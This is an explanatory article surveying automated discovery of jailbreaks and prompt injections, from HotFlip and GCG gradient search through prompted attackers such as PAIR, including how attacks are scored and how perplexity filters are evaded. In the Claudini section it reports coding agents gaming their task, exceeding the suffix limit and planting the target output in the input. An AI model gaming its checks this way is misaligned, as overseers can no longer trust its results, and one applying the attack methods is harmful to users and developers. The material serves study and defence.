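# Automated discovery of jailbreaks and prompt injections: from gradient search to self-play attackers

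## Jailbreaks, prompt injections and how attacks are scored

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse certain requests and to follow instructions only from certain people, but people keep finding inputs that get around this training. Automated discovery of jailbreaks and prompt injections means writing a program, or training a second model, to look for those inputs in place of a human tester. This program or model is called the attacker, and the model it attacks is the target. The earliest attackers, from 2018, used a model's gradients (a calculation of how small changes to the input would change the output) to search for strings of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. From 2022, researchers prompted language models to write attacks in ordinary prose, and also trained them to do so with reinforcement learning, which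 rewards a model for each success. The newest attackers learn at the same time as their targets. Developers run these searches on their own models to find weaknesses before anyone else does, and many now train their next model on the attacks they find.

### Two kinds of attack

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. For example, a model that has refused to write a spam message may write it when the user sets the request in a made-up story about an assistant with no restrictions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described such scenarios as the typical jailbreak of ChatGPT's first months.

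A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an instruction its developer or user did not authorise. It is direct when somebody enters it in the chat. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives a harmless example in which a developer sets up a model to list the main verbs in whatever a user pastes in. A user then pastes in a text saying that the model is now a greeting bot and must reply only with a greeting. The model should list the main verbs in that text, and the injection has worked if it replies with a greeting instead.

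Greshake and colleagues introduced the term "indirect injection" for instructions that a third party, not the user, plants in material the model will read later. For example, a user asks for a summary of a web page, the page contains an instruction to include a link to another site, and the model includes the link in its summary. The instructions can also be in an email, a code repository, an image, or a snippet that the user copies from a website without reading it closely.

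In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *PIPETTE*), so the model can simply refuse. In an indirect injection, the user is innocent and the planted text is mixed with material the model needs for the task, so the model has to ignore that text and still use the rest. A jailbreaker wants unsafe content, whereas someone planting an injection may want anything the user did not, even just a reply in the wrong language. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes earlier automated attackers' difficulty with injections to this range of goals, which no single grader covers.

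### Who may give orders

Prompt injections work because a model receives everything as text and has no formal way to tell instructions from data. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full rights, whoever wrote it. They trained the model to give highest priority to the system message, which the application's developer writes, followed by the user's message, the model's own earlier outputs, and finally the output of tools, such as search results. The model should still follow lower-ranked instructions when they are compatible with higher-ranked ones. For example, a bot that the developer has set up as a car salesman should speak Spanish if the user asks, but should ignore or decline a request to become a gardening helper.

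OpenAI later published a fuller order of priority in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The company's rules now rank above the developer's. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* divides the company's rules into two levels, "root" and "system" (so "system" no longer means the developer's message), and states that neither developers nor users can override them. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary, lists the order as platform, developer, user and guideline, with untrusted data ignored by default. Guidelines are defaults that a user or developer may change.

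Under this ranking, a direct injection puts the user's text above the developer's, and an indirect injection puts a tool's output above everyone else's. Jailbreaks fit less neatly because, as Wallace and colleagues note, they often contradict no earlier instruction in the conversation, only the safety behaviour that the model learned in training. The Model Spec closes that gap by giving hard safety rules their own rank, above all others. These rankings describe how developers want a trained model to behave, but the model may still behave differently. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) finds that a model can internally give too much weight to a lower-priority request.

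### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access can read the target's weights and gradients, and so can calculate which token changes are likely to help. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Some services return the probabilities the model assigned to its next tokens, so an attacker can tell when a new wording moved the model towards complying, even if it still refused. More often, the attacker sees only the replies and has to learn from the text of each refusal. The attacker with the least access writes the text in advance, plants it on a web page and never sees any of the target's responses.

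White-box access is also less useful against an agent, a model that acts through tools such as an email client or a browser. An agent alternates between writing text and calling tools, and gradients do not pass through a tool call. He and colleagues therefore tested only attacks that need no gradients, but assumed that the attacker knows how the defence works and can query the agent repeatedly. Machine-learning researchers use "adaptive" for one of these assumptions and security researchers use it for the other. Adaptive attacks in either sense have become the expected test of a defence.

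Correct knowledge of the victim seems to help an attacker less than one might expect. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) planted the same message in the data of an agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, varying only how it named the user and the model. The attack met its goal in 45.8% of cases when the message named neither, and in 47.7% when it named both correctly. Naming the wrong user or the wrong model roughly halved the success rate.

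### The attack success rate and the number of tries

Nearly every result in this field is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts or scenarios in which the attack achieves its goal. The choice between attempts and scenarios can change the figure greatly, and a single publication may use both. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post about an attacker of that name, reports success against an older model in 84% of scenarios, and elsewhere reports an average over all attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that the name is misleading, because the usual ASR counts goals met rather than attacks that worked. Whether an attack is new and whether it also works on another model need separate measures.

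The arithmetic is short. Let p be the chance that one try succeeds and k the number of tries. If the tries are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 4% chance of success (p = 0.04) and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts (k = 50) is 1 − 0.96^50, or about 87%. The chance is about 34% with ten attempts and 98% with a hundred. The same attacker can therefore have a reported success rate of 4% or 87%, depending on whether the score is based on one attempt or 50.

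Real tries are not independent, however. Goals differ in difficulty, so a failed first try is evidence that the goal is hard and that the second try will fail too. Take 100 goals with an average chance of 4% per try. If every goal has exactly that chance, 50 tries per goal should succeed on about 87 of them. If half the goals have an 8% chance and the other half have none, the average is unchanged, but 50 tries succeed on about 49. If four goals always succeed and the other 96 never do, 50 tries succeed on only four. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of this spread in two of Meta's Llama 2 models. Making the replies more random left the one-try ASR near 0.2 at most settings, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 samples rose because more prompts moved from practically no chance to a small one.

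The attacker's behaviour also makes the tries depend on one another. An attacker that revises after each refusal may do better on its fortieth try than on its first, while one that keeps rewording a single idea can fail fifty times for the same reason. Sometimes the provider ends the run by suspending the account. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) mentions that harmful queries to proprietary models frequently triggered suspensions. The formula is useful for showing how strongly k affects a result, but it is a poor way to predict the result of 50 tries from that of one, so a researcher who wants the 50-try figure has to run all 50.

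### The judge

Somebody or something has to decide whether a reply counts as a success. This judge may be a person, a program that looks for set phrases, or, very often now, another language model. Its errors go straight into the ASR. Suppose an attack truly succeeds with probability α, and the judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes (the true positive rate) and wrongly passes a share FPR of the failures (the false positive rate). The ASR to expect is then

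TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which an attack truly succeeds half the time on each of two targets, and the judge is right in 80% of cases on both. The measured ASR is 60% for the first target and 46% for the second. On the first, the judge labels 90% of real successes and 30% of failures as successes. On the second, it labels 76% of real successes and 16% of failures as successes. Equal judge accuracy therefore doesn't make the measured ASRs comparable, because the judge can overcount successes on one target and undercount them on the other.

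Changing the judge can reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable to an attack. In results by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which Chouldechova and colleagues cite, an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a judge built on ChatGPT.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* is the most direct check on judges here. It compares four judge models with human labels on 6,642 replies, which five attack methods had drawn from four open-weight models, and finds the judges on average only slightly better than chance. People labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already scored as harmful, so the sample lacks the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The result therefore understates how accurate judges are in general, but this is the right sample for checking the ASR, because a study would have counted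 exactly these replies as successes.

Repeated tries make the problem worse because the formula for k tries also applies to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly scores one refusal in a thousand as a success, a thousand refusals will yield at least one false success about 63% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tests Best-of-N, an attack that resends a request with random changes to its characters, with up to 10,000 tries per request, and finds that such false positives disproportionately inflate its success rate.

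Researchers can often score attacks on agents without a judge model. AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank, and uses ordinary code to check whether the attacker's email was sent or the money was transferred. The team did not trust a language model to do this check because an injection that could hijack the agent might also hijack the judge.

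### Comparisons that mislead

The most common problem in comparing attacks is that they were given different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study by Huang and colleagues that had reported an ASR of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for GCG, a gradient search for a string to append to the request. The study had scored GCG on one reply per request but its own method on the best of 392. Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 supposedly harmful requests from a study by Chu and colleagues and sent them to a Llama 2 model with no attack, sampling 50 replies to each at a very random setting. At least one reply passed the judge for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods tested by Chu and colleagues had scored 88% on that model, with about 50 tries and a somewhat different judge, so it is hard to say how much of the 88% was due to the method.

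Part of the problem was the requests themselves. Chu and colleagues had reported that between 31% and 52% of them, depending on the model, succeeded on the first try with no attack. Some were for things that providers don't forbid, such as tips for using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests in the political activities category clearly violated OpenAI's policy. A request that the target would have fulfilled anyway adds to the ASR of every attacker that tries it. Any study can guard against this by running the plain requests with the same number of tries and reporting their success rate beside the attack's.

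ASRs measured on different targets are not comparable either, since a high ASR may come from a strong attacker or a weak model. We can infer little about current models from a fixed attack's success on GPT-4o. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates fresh attacks for AgentDojo's tasks, reports that a fixed attack's ASR stays below 10% on DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence in place. Even renaming an agent's tools can change the ASR. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) finds that doing so, with the threat unchanged, moved the ASR only slightly on AgentDojo but noticeably on two other agent benchmarks.

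### Why an agent's own task belongs in the score

An agent that does nothing is safe from injection but useless, so a low ASR alone does not show that an agent is good. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore report three numbers. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks. The other two numbers are measured on cases that each pair one user task with one attacker's goal. The targeted ASR is the share of these cases in which the attacker's goal is met. Utility under attack is the share in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.

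A model can seem resistant to attack because it is too weak to carry out the attacker's task. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), a small Llama model carried out the attacker's task in 4.24% of cases, but it completed the user's task in only 24.85%. Debenedetti and colleagues had found that the more capable models of 2024 were easier to attack, probably because the weaker ones failed at the attacker's task as they did at others.

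Defences can likewise achieve a low ASR while making the agent less able to complete its tasks. *AutoDojo* found that, on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the PIGuard filter cut the fixed attack's ASR to 0.0% but also cut the agent's completion of ordinary tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%. *CT0* (2026) tested several guards on a small set of AgentDojo tasks. A guard built from fixed text patterns stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent finished only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 with no guard. Two model-based guards had similar ASRs, letting through four and two attacks, but the agent completed 13 of 32 ordinary tasks with the first and 22 with the second, compared with 23 with no guard.

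## Gradient search for attack strings, from 2018

The first gradient attacks changed an input one character or token at a time. Most were designed to make a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, choose the wrong category. It took about five more years before the same idea could reliably jailbreak a chatbot.

### From altered headlines to universal triggers

Gradient attacks were first used on images, because a program can change a pixel's brightness slightly but can't change one letter gradually into another. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which was presented at a conference in 2018, worked around this by writing each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per character of the alphabet, where the current character's entry is 1 and all others are 0. The gradient estimates how much the model's loss (a measure of its error) would rise if each entry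 grew. Subtracting the current character's figure from the new character's gives the estimated effect of a swap. One forward and one backward pass through the model are therefore enough to rank every possible swap in the text, whereas testing them directly would take a forward pass for each.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that sorted news stories into four categories. Changing one letter in the word "mood" moved a story about Soweto's anniversary from World to Science/Technology. When allowed to change up to 10% of the characters, the attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even counting only mistakes made with at least 90% confidence. Human readers' median accuracy fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%. Training the classifier on such attacks, an early case of adversarial training, cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 69%. Swapping whole words was much harder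 because the new sentence had to keep its meaning. If "good" becomes "bad" in a film review, the classifier should change its answer. With that restriction, the attack worked on only 41 reviews, 2% of those the model had classified correctly.

HotFlip computes a new attack for every text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a few tokens that would work in front of any text. They averaged the gradient over a batch of examples, swapped tokens to make the wrong answer more likely across the batch, and repeated. Putting three unrelated words in front of positive film reviews lowered a sentiment model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. For models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, the single word "nobody" turned 99.43% of one model's correct "follows" cases into "contradicts", which exposed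 a known bias in the training data. Wallace and colleagues also found a trigger that made the language model GPT-2 write racist text whatever the user entered. This is close to a jailbreak, but GPT-2 had no safety training to overcome.

### A better search, and a failed attack on chatbots

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but replacing a whole token is a large one, so the estimate can be wrong. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used the estimate only to shortlist tokens for one position, then ran the model on each candidate and kept the best. They were studying what facts and skills a model had picked up in training, not attacking it, and searched for fill-in-the-blank prompts that would bring these out. On a test of factual knowledge, the model ranked the right answer first 43.3% of the time with their prompts, compared with 34.1% with the best earlier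 single prompts.

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, June 2023) tested two searches of this family on chat models, and both mostly failed. The stronger one, ARCA, could place 30 tokens after the user's question, and the goal was to make the model produce a chosen toxic phrase. It succeeded in 84% of cases on GPT-2 but only 8% on Vicuna, an open chatbot trained to avoid such output. The other, GBDA, succeeded in 16% of cases on GPT-2 and 1% on Vicuna.

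To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the searches were weak, Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions. After the word "Barack", a model almost always writes "Obama", but a few rare openings, such as one with an unclosed bracket, make it write a closing bracket. They tried a very large number of short sequences in front of such words on GPT-2, picked out the rarest continuation, and tested whether each search could find a sequence that produced it. ARCA solved 11.1% of the test cases, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. GBDA solved 3.1% and 9.5%. Since both searches missed most of the solutions known to exist, their failure to break a model can't show that it is safe. On models that also accept images, where the attacker can adjust continuous pixel values, the team's attacks succeeded every time. They conjectured that a better text search would work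 similarly well against text-only models.

### How GCG works

A month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a better search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Carlini and Nasr were co-authors. GCG leaves the user's request unchanged and appends a suffix, usually 20 tokens long, which it improves over 500 steps.

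It first needs a goal that it can measure. Specifying the whole forbidden answer would be impractical, since many answers would do and each fits only one request. GCG therefore aims for an affirmative opening that repeats the request. If the request is for a limerick, the opening is "Sure, here is a limerick". A model that has begun this way usually carries on and complies. Aiming only for the word "Sure" would be riskier, because the search might find a suffix that replaces the request with an innocent one. If the tokens of the opening are t₁ to t_H, the loss is

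loss = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | request and suffix),

which is the sum of −log p over the tokens of the opening, each given everything before it. The lower the loss, the likelier the opening.

Each step then has three parts:

1. GCG computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at every position in the suffix. At each position it keeps the 256 tokens with the most promising estimates, which gives 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps.
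2. It draws 512 of these swaps at random and runs the model on each to get the exact loss.
3. It makes the one swap with the lowest exact loss and starts the next step from there.

The only real difference between GCG and AutoPrompt is where they test replacements. AutoPrompt picks one position in advance, while GCG tests replacements across the whole suffix. Zou and colleagues found that this made a surprisingly large difference for the same number of model runs.

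A made-up example shows why the exact check is necessary. Suppose a model refuses to write limericks, and the suffix so far is two exclamation marks. The model gives the opening "Sure, here is a limerick" a probability of 4%, so the loss is −ln 0.04 = 3.22. GCG shortlists two tokens for each position, which makes four possible swaps, and draws three of them to test.

| Swap | Change in loss predicted by the gradient | Actual probability of the opening | Actual loss |
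|---|---|---|---|
| First token to "verse" | −1.5 | 3% | 3.51 |
| First token to "lamp" | −0.9 | 8% | 2.53 |
| Second token to "seven" | −1.2 | 12% | 2.12 |

The gradient ranks "verse" highest, but that swap would make the opening less likely. GCG selects "seven", which triples the probability, and begins the next step with an exclamation mark followed by "seven". It never tests the fourth swap, which might have raised the probability more.

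To make a suffix universal, GCG adds up the losses for many requests. Suppose the model also refuses sonnets. One swap lowers the loss by 1.0 for the limerick but raises it by 0.8 for the sonnet, a total change of −0.2. Another swap lowers both by 0.3, a total change of −0.6, so GCG picks the second. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. The sum can also include losses from several models if they divide text into the same tokens.

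Each step takes 512 test runs and one gradient calculation, or 513 model evaluations, so 500 steps take 256,500 evaluations on one model and 513,000 on two. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) gives the latter figure as GCG's budget, and estimates that attacks such as GCG need five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image models. A universal suffix for 25 requests could need 25 times as many evaluations per model, about 6.4 million, though the real number is lower because the attack adds the requests gradually. The two models that Zou and colleagues attacked most have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens, so without the shortlist, testing every single-token swap in a 20-token suffix would take 640,000 evaluations per step.

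### What GCG found on the models it attacked

The two models were Vicuna-7B and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, both from 2023. In one test, GCG had to make the model output an exact harmful string. In the others, it had to get the model to make a reasonable attempt at complying with a harmful request. The table gives the share of strings or requests on which each method succeeded.

| Test | AutoPrompt, Vicuna | GCG, Vicuna | AutoPrompt, Llama 2 | GCG, Llama 2 |
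|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact strings, a new search for each | 25% | 88% | 3% | 57% |
| Requests, a new suffix for each | 95% | 99% | 45% | 56% |
| One suffix, on the 25 requests it was built from | 96% | 100% | 36% | 88% |
| The same suffix, on 100 new requests | 98% | 98% | 35% | 84% |

GCG has a clear advantage at producing exact strings and on Llama 2. But on Vicuna, the older AutoPrompt got almost as many requests answered when Zou and colleagues gave it the same affirmative opening as a target. A month earlier, ARCA had reached only 8% on Vicuna when it had to force a particular toxic phrase. The two tests differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests the choice of opening contributed much of the improvement, perhaps as much as the better search did.

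On Llama 2, one suffix shared by 25 requests succeeded more often than a separate suffix for each (88% against 56%). This is surprising, since a separate suffix has to work on only one request. Perhaps a suffix built from many requests has to make the model more compliant in general, while a suffix built from one can lower the loss without keeping the model compliant past the opening words. The shared suffix also worked on most requests that were not used to build it, so an attacker could run the search once and reuse the result. Some suffixes also worked on commercial models that were not used in the search.

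GCG adds little to earlier methods, so Zou and colleagues asked why nobody had managed this before. They guessed that researchers had been thinking about classifiers, where an attack counts only if the text keeps its meaning. That condition had limited HotFlip's word swaps to 2% of reviews. It doesn't apply to jailbreaks, because the model should refuse a harmful request whatever text follows it.

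### Why the strings look like noise, and how filters catch them

A typical GCG suffix is a jumble of words, fragments of words and punctuation. The loss measures only how likely the target opening of the reply is, so nothing in the search favours grammar, and the search changes the suffix by single swaps from an arbitrary start. AutoPrompt's best prompt for judging film reviews, a harmless task, was also a run of unrelated words. But Zou and colleagues found one suffix with a readable phrase, roughly an instruction to restate the request beginning with "Sure", which is what the loss rewarded. They had the impression that searches over more requests and models produced more of this structure.

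Text like this is easy to detect because a language model finds it improbable. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of n tokens w₁ to w_n,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ | the tokens before wᵢ)).

If a model gives every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. A filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold, but a long, ordinary prompt can hide a short, noisy suffix in the average. If 180 ordinary tokens with an average log probability of −3 are followed by 20 noisy ones with an average of −9, the whole prompt has a perplexity of about 37. That might not look suspicious compared with 20 for the ordinary part alone. The noisy part alone has a perplexity of about 8,100, so a windowed filter checks short stretches of the prompt separately.

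Jain and colleagues tried both filters against GCG on five open models. They set the threshold just high enough to let through every harmful request without a suffix. With a suffix, at most 1% of the attacks got past the plain filter and practically none got past the windowed one. But the plain filter also wrongly flagged an average of 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed one 9%. Jain and colleagues considered rejecting so many innocent users untenable, and suggested using the filter to decide which prompts need a closer look.

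An attacker who knows about the filter can add perplexity to the loss, so that the search looks for suffixes that are both effective and fluent. When Jain and colleagues tried this, GCG could not achieve both. With a small weight on perplexity, most attacks got past the plain filter but not the windowed one, and with a larger weight the attack stopped working. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the average ASR from 32% to 52% and the share of attacks that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. In image recognition, by contrast, attackers have generally managed to add such a condition and still succeed. Jain and colleagues claimed only that the search methods of 2023 were too weak to beat text filters, not that these filters are safer in principle.

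### The turn to readable attacks

Later attackers responded to perplexity filters with low-perplexity text. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had already done something similar against classifiers, replacing the odd words of universal triggers with phrases that looked natural to people. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) links the growing interest in low-perplexity jailbreaks directly to the spread of filters. It also notes that attackers generally compute perplexity with the target model, whereas defenders more often use one separate model for all prompts.

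That choice affects how well a filter works. *LatentBreak* (2025), which guides its search by the target model's internal representations, compares its attack with GCG and several others under three perplexity detectors. The first uses the target model to compute average perplexity over the whole prompt. The second also uses the target model but computes perplexity over a sliding window, and the third uses a sliding window with a different model. Models differ in how well they pick out a short improbable stretch of text, so a filter that works with one model may miss attacks with another.

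*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, in Google's tests on its Gemini 1.5 models, a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against a token search that produces unreadable strings but poorly against an attack that produces readable text. Code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and can trigger false alarms. An agent's tools often return all three, so the filter is likely to be least practical on tool outputs, where indirect injections arrive.

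Text doesn't have to be fluent to get past some filters. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) studies planted documents that a system retrieves while answering a question. Repeating the planted text within the document lowered its perplexity to 14.4, below the average for clean documents, because repeated text is easy for a language model to predict. A separate filter could look for repetition. The more general response to filters was to give up single-token swaps and have a program evolve readable prompts or a language model write them, which produces fluent text from the start.

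### Why tool-using agents resist the method

GCG also depends on computing the probability of its goal in one forward pass. An attacker wants a harmful answer, but optimizing for that directly would mean generating the whole answer token by token and backpropagating through every pass. Carlini and colleagues gave this as a reason to target the beginning of the response instead. This works on chatbots because the rest of the answer tends to follow from the opening.

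An agent may carry out the attacker's goal many steps after it reads the injection. Suppose a user asks an agent to choose a restaurant, and one restaurant's web page contains an injection whose goal is to add an entry called "hello" to the user's calendar. The agent reads the page, writes some reasoning, searches for reviews, and reads the results before it might open the calendar. If the attacker holds this whole transcript fixed, it can use gradients to estimate how changing each token on the page would affect the probability of the calendar entry. But changing a token may lead the agent to write a different search, which returns different reviews. The search engine provides no gradient, so the estimate can't account for this change and applies to a transcript that no longer occurs.

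The attacker could still run the whole agent after every swap. At GCG's settings that would take 256,000 full runs, each with several model calls and tool calls, and the attacker would have no reliable gradient to narrow down which swaps to try. The method is more practical when the agent would take the unwanted action immediately after reading the injected text, because no tool call comes in between. Even then, the attacker needs the model's weights and a good idea of what will be in the agent's context. OpenAI, whose GPT-Red attacks agents by other means, says that optimised strings often take many queries to find and transfer poorly to new models or settings. It regards GPT-Red and string optimisation as complementary.

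### Claudini: coding agents improve the algorithm

Gradient search has kept improving against targets that respond in a single step, and more than 30 methods now build on GCG or compete with it. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues gave these methods to coding agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, and asked for a better one. The agent wrote new search algorithms rather than attack strings. In each of about a hundred rounds, it wrote an algorithm in Python, ran it on a fixed computing budget and checked the resulting loss before trying again.

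One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. An attack succeeded if a 30-token suffix made the model skip its reasoning and label a harmful message safe. The agent developed its algorithms on one harmful query. Panfilov and colleagues then tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, limiting each attack to 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. The best existing method, a GCG variant called I-GCG, succeeded on 47.5%. The best algorithms from two separate agent runs succeeded on 75% and 80%. I-GCG had reached a lower loss than either on the development query but a much higher one on the test queries, so the agent's algorithms generalised better.

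The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Forty queries is a small sample, and the figure for each agent run is the highest ASR that any of its 100 algorithms achieved on those same queries. A set of 100 algorithms has more chances to produce a lucky score than a set of 33 existing methods.

The other experiment is more striking because the agent developed its algorithms on a task with no harmful content, making three older open models output random sequences of ten tokens. The team then used the algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist it. The goal was to make the model output one set word instead of carrying out the user's harmless instruction. The best agent-written algorithm succeeded on all 50 instructions, compared with 82% for the best existing method after its settings were tuned with Optuna, a standard program for this. On the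 smaller 8B version, the best results were 92% for an algorithm by another agent, Kimi K2.6, and 84% for one by Opus. The algorithms carried over to the new models, but they still needed Meta-SecAlign's own gradients to compute each suffix.

Panfilov and colleagues give different figures in two abstracts of *Claudini*. One, apparently the earlier, reports up to 40% for the agents' methods against at most 10% for existing methods on the safeguard model, and 100% against 56% on Meta-SecAlign-70B. The other reports up to 80% against under 50%, and 100% against 82%. Both describe attacks on the same two models, and in both the safeguard figures are for weapons queries, so a change of target does not explain the difference. The higher figures come from the tests described above, with the stated budget and, for the injections, the tuned baseline. The abstract with the lower figures gives no budget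 and does not mention tuning. A larger budget could explain why both the agents' methods and existing ones did better on the safeguard, and 56% may be the score of an untuned method, but neither abstract confirms this. The difference affects how impressive the result is, because the agents' lead on the safeguard is fourfold in one version and less than twofold in the other.

The agents got most of their improvement by combining parts of published methods and tuning the settings. Their few new ideas were mainly ways to get a stalled search moving again, such as changing some tokens at random. Panfilov and colleagues saw no fundamentally new algorithm, though they suspect this was partly because their set-up made the agent run a full attack to test any idea. Opus did much worse without the library of earlier methods. Starting from GCG alone, even with internet access, it reached a loss of 2.12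 on the random-token task, compared with 0.12 with the full library. The agents also optimised only the loss, with no penalty for noisy text, so their success does not show whether a stronger search could beat a perplexity filter, the question Jain and colleagues raised.

Some of the apparent progress was cheating. Late in one run on the safeguard model, after about 95 versions, Claude started to lengthen the suffix beyond the limit, try many random seeds and begin each search from the previous best suffix. These changes sharply lowered the loss on the query it was working on but did not help on the held-out queries. On the random-token task, one GPT-5.5 version put the desired output directly into the starting input, and the team excluded that version from the main comparison.

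## Language models prompted to write and refine attacks, from 2022

Language models can write fluent attacks with only black-box access to the target. Researchers first used them as attackers in 2022, a year before GCG, more to find test questions than to find jailbreaks.

### One model asks and another answers

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, to write test questions for a chatbot also built on Gopher. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its faults.) A smaller classifier marked each of the chatbot's replies as offensive or not. The team wanted ordinary questions that a user might ask. The chatbot had only a written prompt describing how to behave and no safety training to overcome, so most of what the team found would not count as a jailbreak.

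They generated the questions in four ways:

1. In zero-shot generation, Gopher continued a one-line prompt that began a list of questions to ask someone. Half a million of these questions drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time, or 18,444 in all.
2. In few-shot generation, the prompt also contained five of those earlier questions as examples. The chance of picking a question as an example was proportional to e^(r/0.1), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive. A question with r = 0.9 was therefore about 55 times as likely to be picked as one with r = 0.5.
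3. In supervised learning, the team trained Gopher further on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies.
4. In reinforcement learning, they rewarded Gopher for drawing offensive replies.

Few-shot generation drew more offensive replies than zero-shot, with about the same variety of questions. Supervised learning was about as effective as few-shot generation, but its questions were less varied. Reinforcement learning drew offensive replies to over 40% of its questions, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because Gopher had learned that asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible usually worked. This is an early case of mode collapse, in which a trained attacker repeats one success and stops exploring, so a high success rate may mean that it has found one weakness thousands of times. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, reinforcement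 learning produced questions about as varied and effective as those of paid human testers. No method was best on both effectiveness and variety.

Perez and colleagues measured variety by how much the questions' wording overlapped. That overlap is enough to identify the "invisible" questions, but it would not reveal an attacker that repeated the same trick in different words.

The questions uncovered several kinds of failure. One offensive joke the chatbot told appeared 546 times in its training data, so developers could remove it from the data. In 1,709 replies, the chatbot repeated at least 13 consecutive words from its training data. When the team changed the prompt to produce questions about phone numbers, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained a phone number, and the chatbot sometimes gave a hospital's number as its own. Offensive replies tended to become more frequent as a conversation went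 on.

Of the 100 phrases most strongly linked to offensive replies, 37 never appeared in an earlier dataset of human attacks on chatbots. The human testers' questions were also more often offensive themselves (36%, compared with 2.3% of the zero-shot questions). Perez and colleagues concluded that the two approaches find different failures and should be used together. They also warned that their method misses any harm the classifier fails to recognise.

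### PAIR: revising after each refusal

By 2023, developers were training chatbots to refuse, and attackers could learn more from reading the refusals. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which runs an attacker, a target and a judge in a loop. The attacker's instructions include a goal, some examples and one of three tactics: role-play, logical argument or an appeal to authority. The attacker writes a prompt, the target replies, and the judge decides whether the reply meets the goal. If it doesn't, the attacker receives the prompt, reply and verdict, then writes a short assessment of what to improve and a new prompt. The attacker has access to the whole history, but the target receives each prompt in a new conversation.

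Suppose the goal is to get a limerick from a model that refuses to write them. The attacker first poses as a teacher who needs an example for a lesson on comic verse. The target declines but offers to explain the form, and the judge returns 0. The attacker infers that the lesson was acceptable and the word "limerick" probably triggered the refusal, so it next requests five funny lines with a given rhyme scheme. The target writes five lines that don't rhyme, and the judge returns 0 again. The attacker then requests help fixing the rhymes, and includes the five lines in its prompt because the target no longer has them. The target returns a limerick, the judge returns 1, and the loop stops after three queries.

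PAIR normally runs 30 of these conversations in parallel with up to three tries each, so it sends at most 90 queries per request. On 100 harmful requests, with the open model Mixtral as attacker, it succeeded on 88% against Vicuna, 48% against a version of GPT-4 and 73% against Gemini Pro. Successful runs took an average of 10 queries against Vicuna and 24 against each of the other two, compared with about 256,000 for GCG. But PAIR succeeded on only 4% of requests against Llama 2 and on 3% and 0% against two early Claude models. All of these targets date from 2023 or early 2024.

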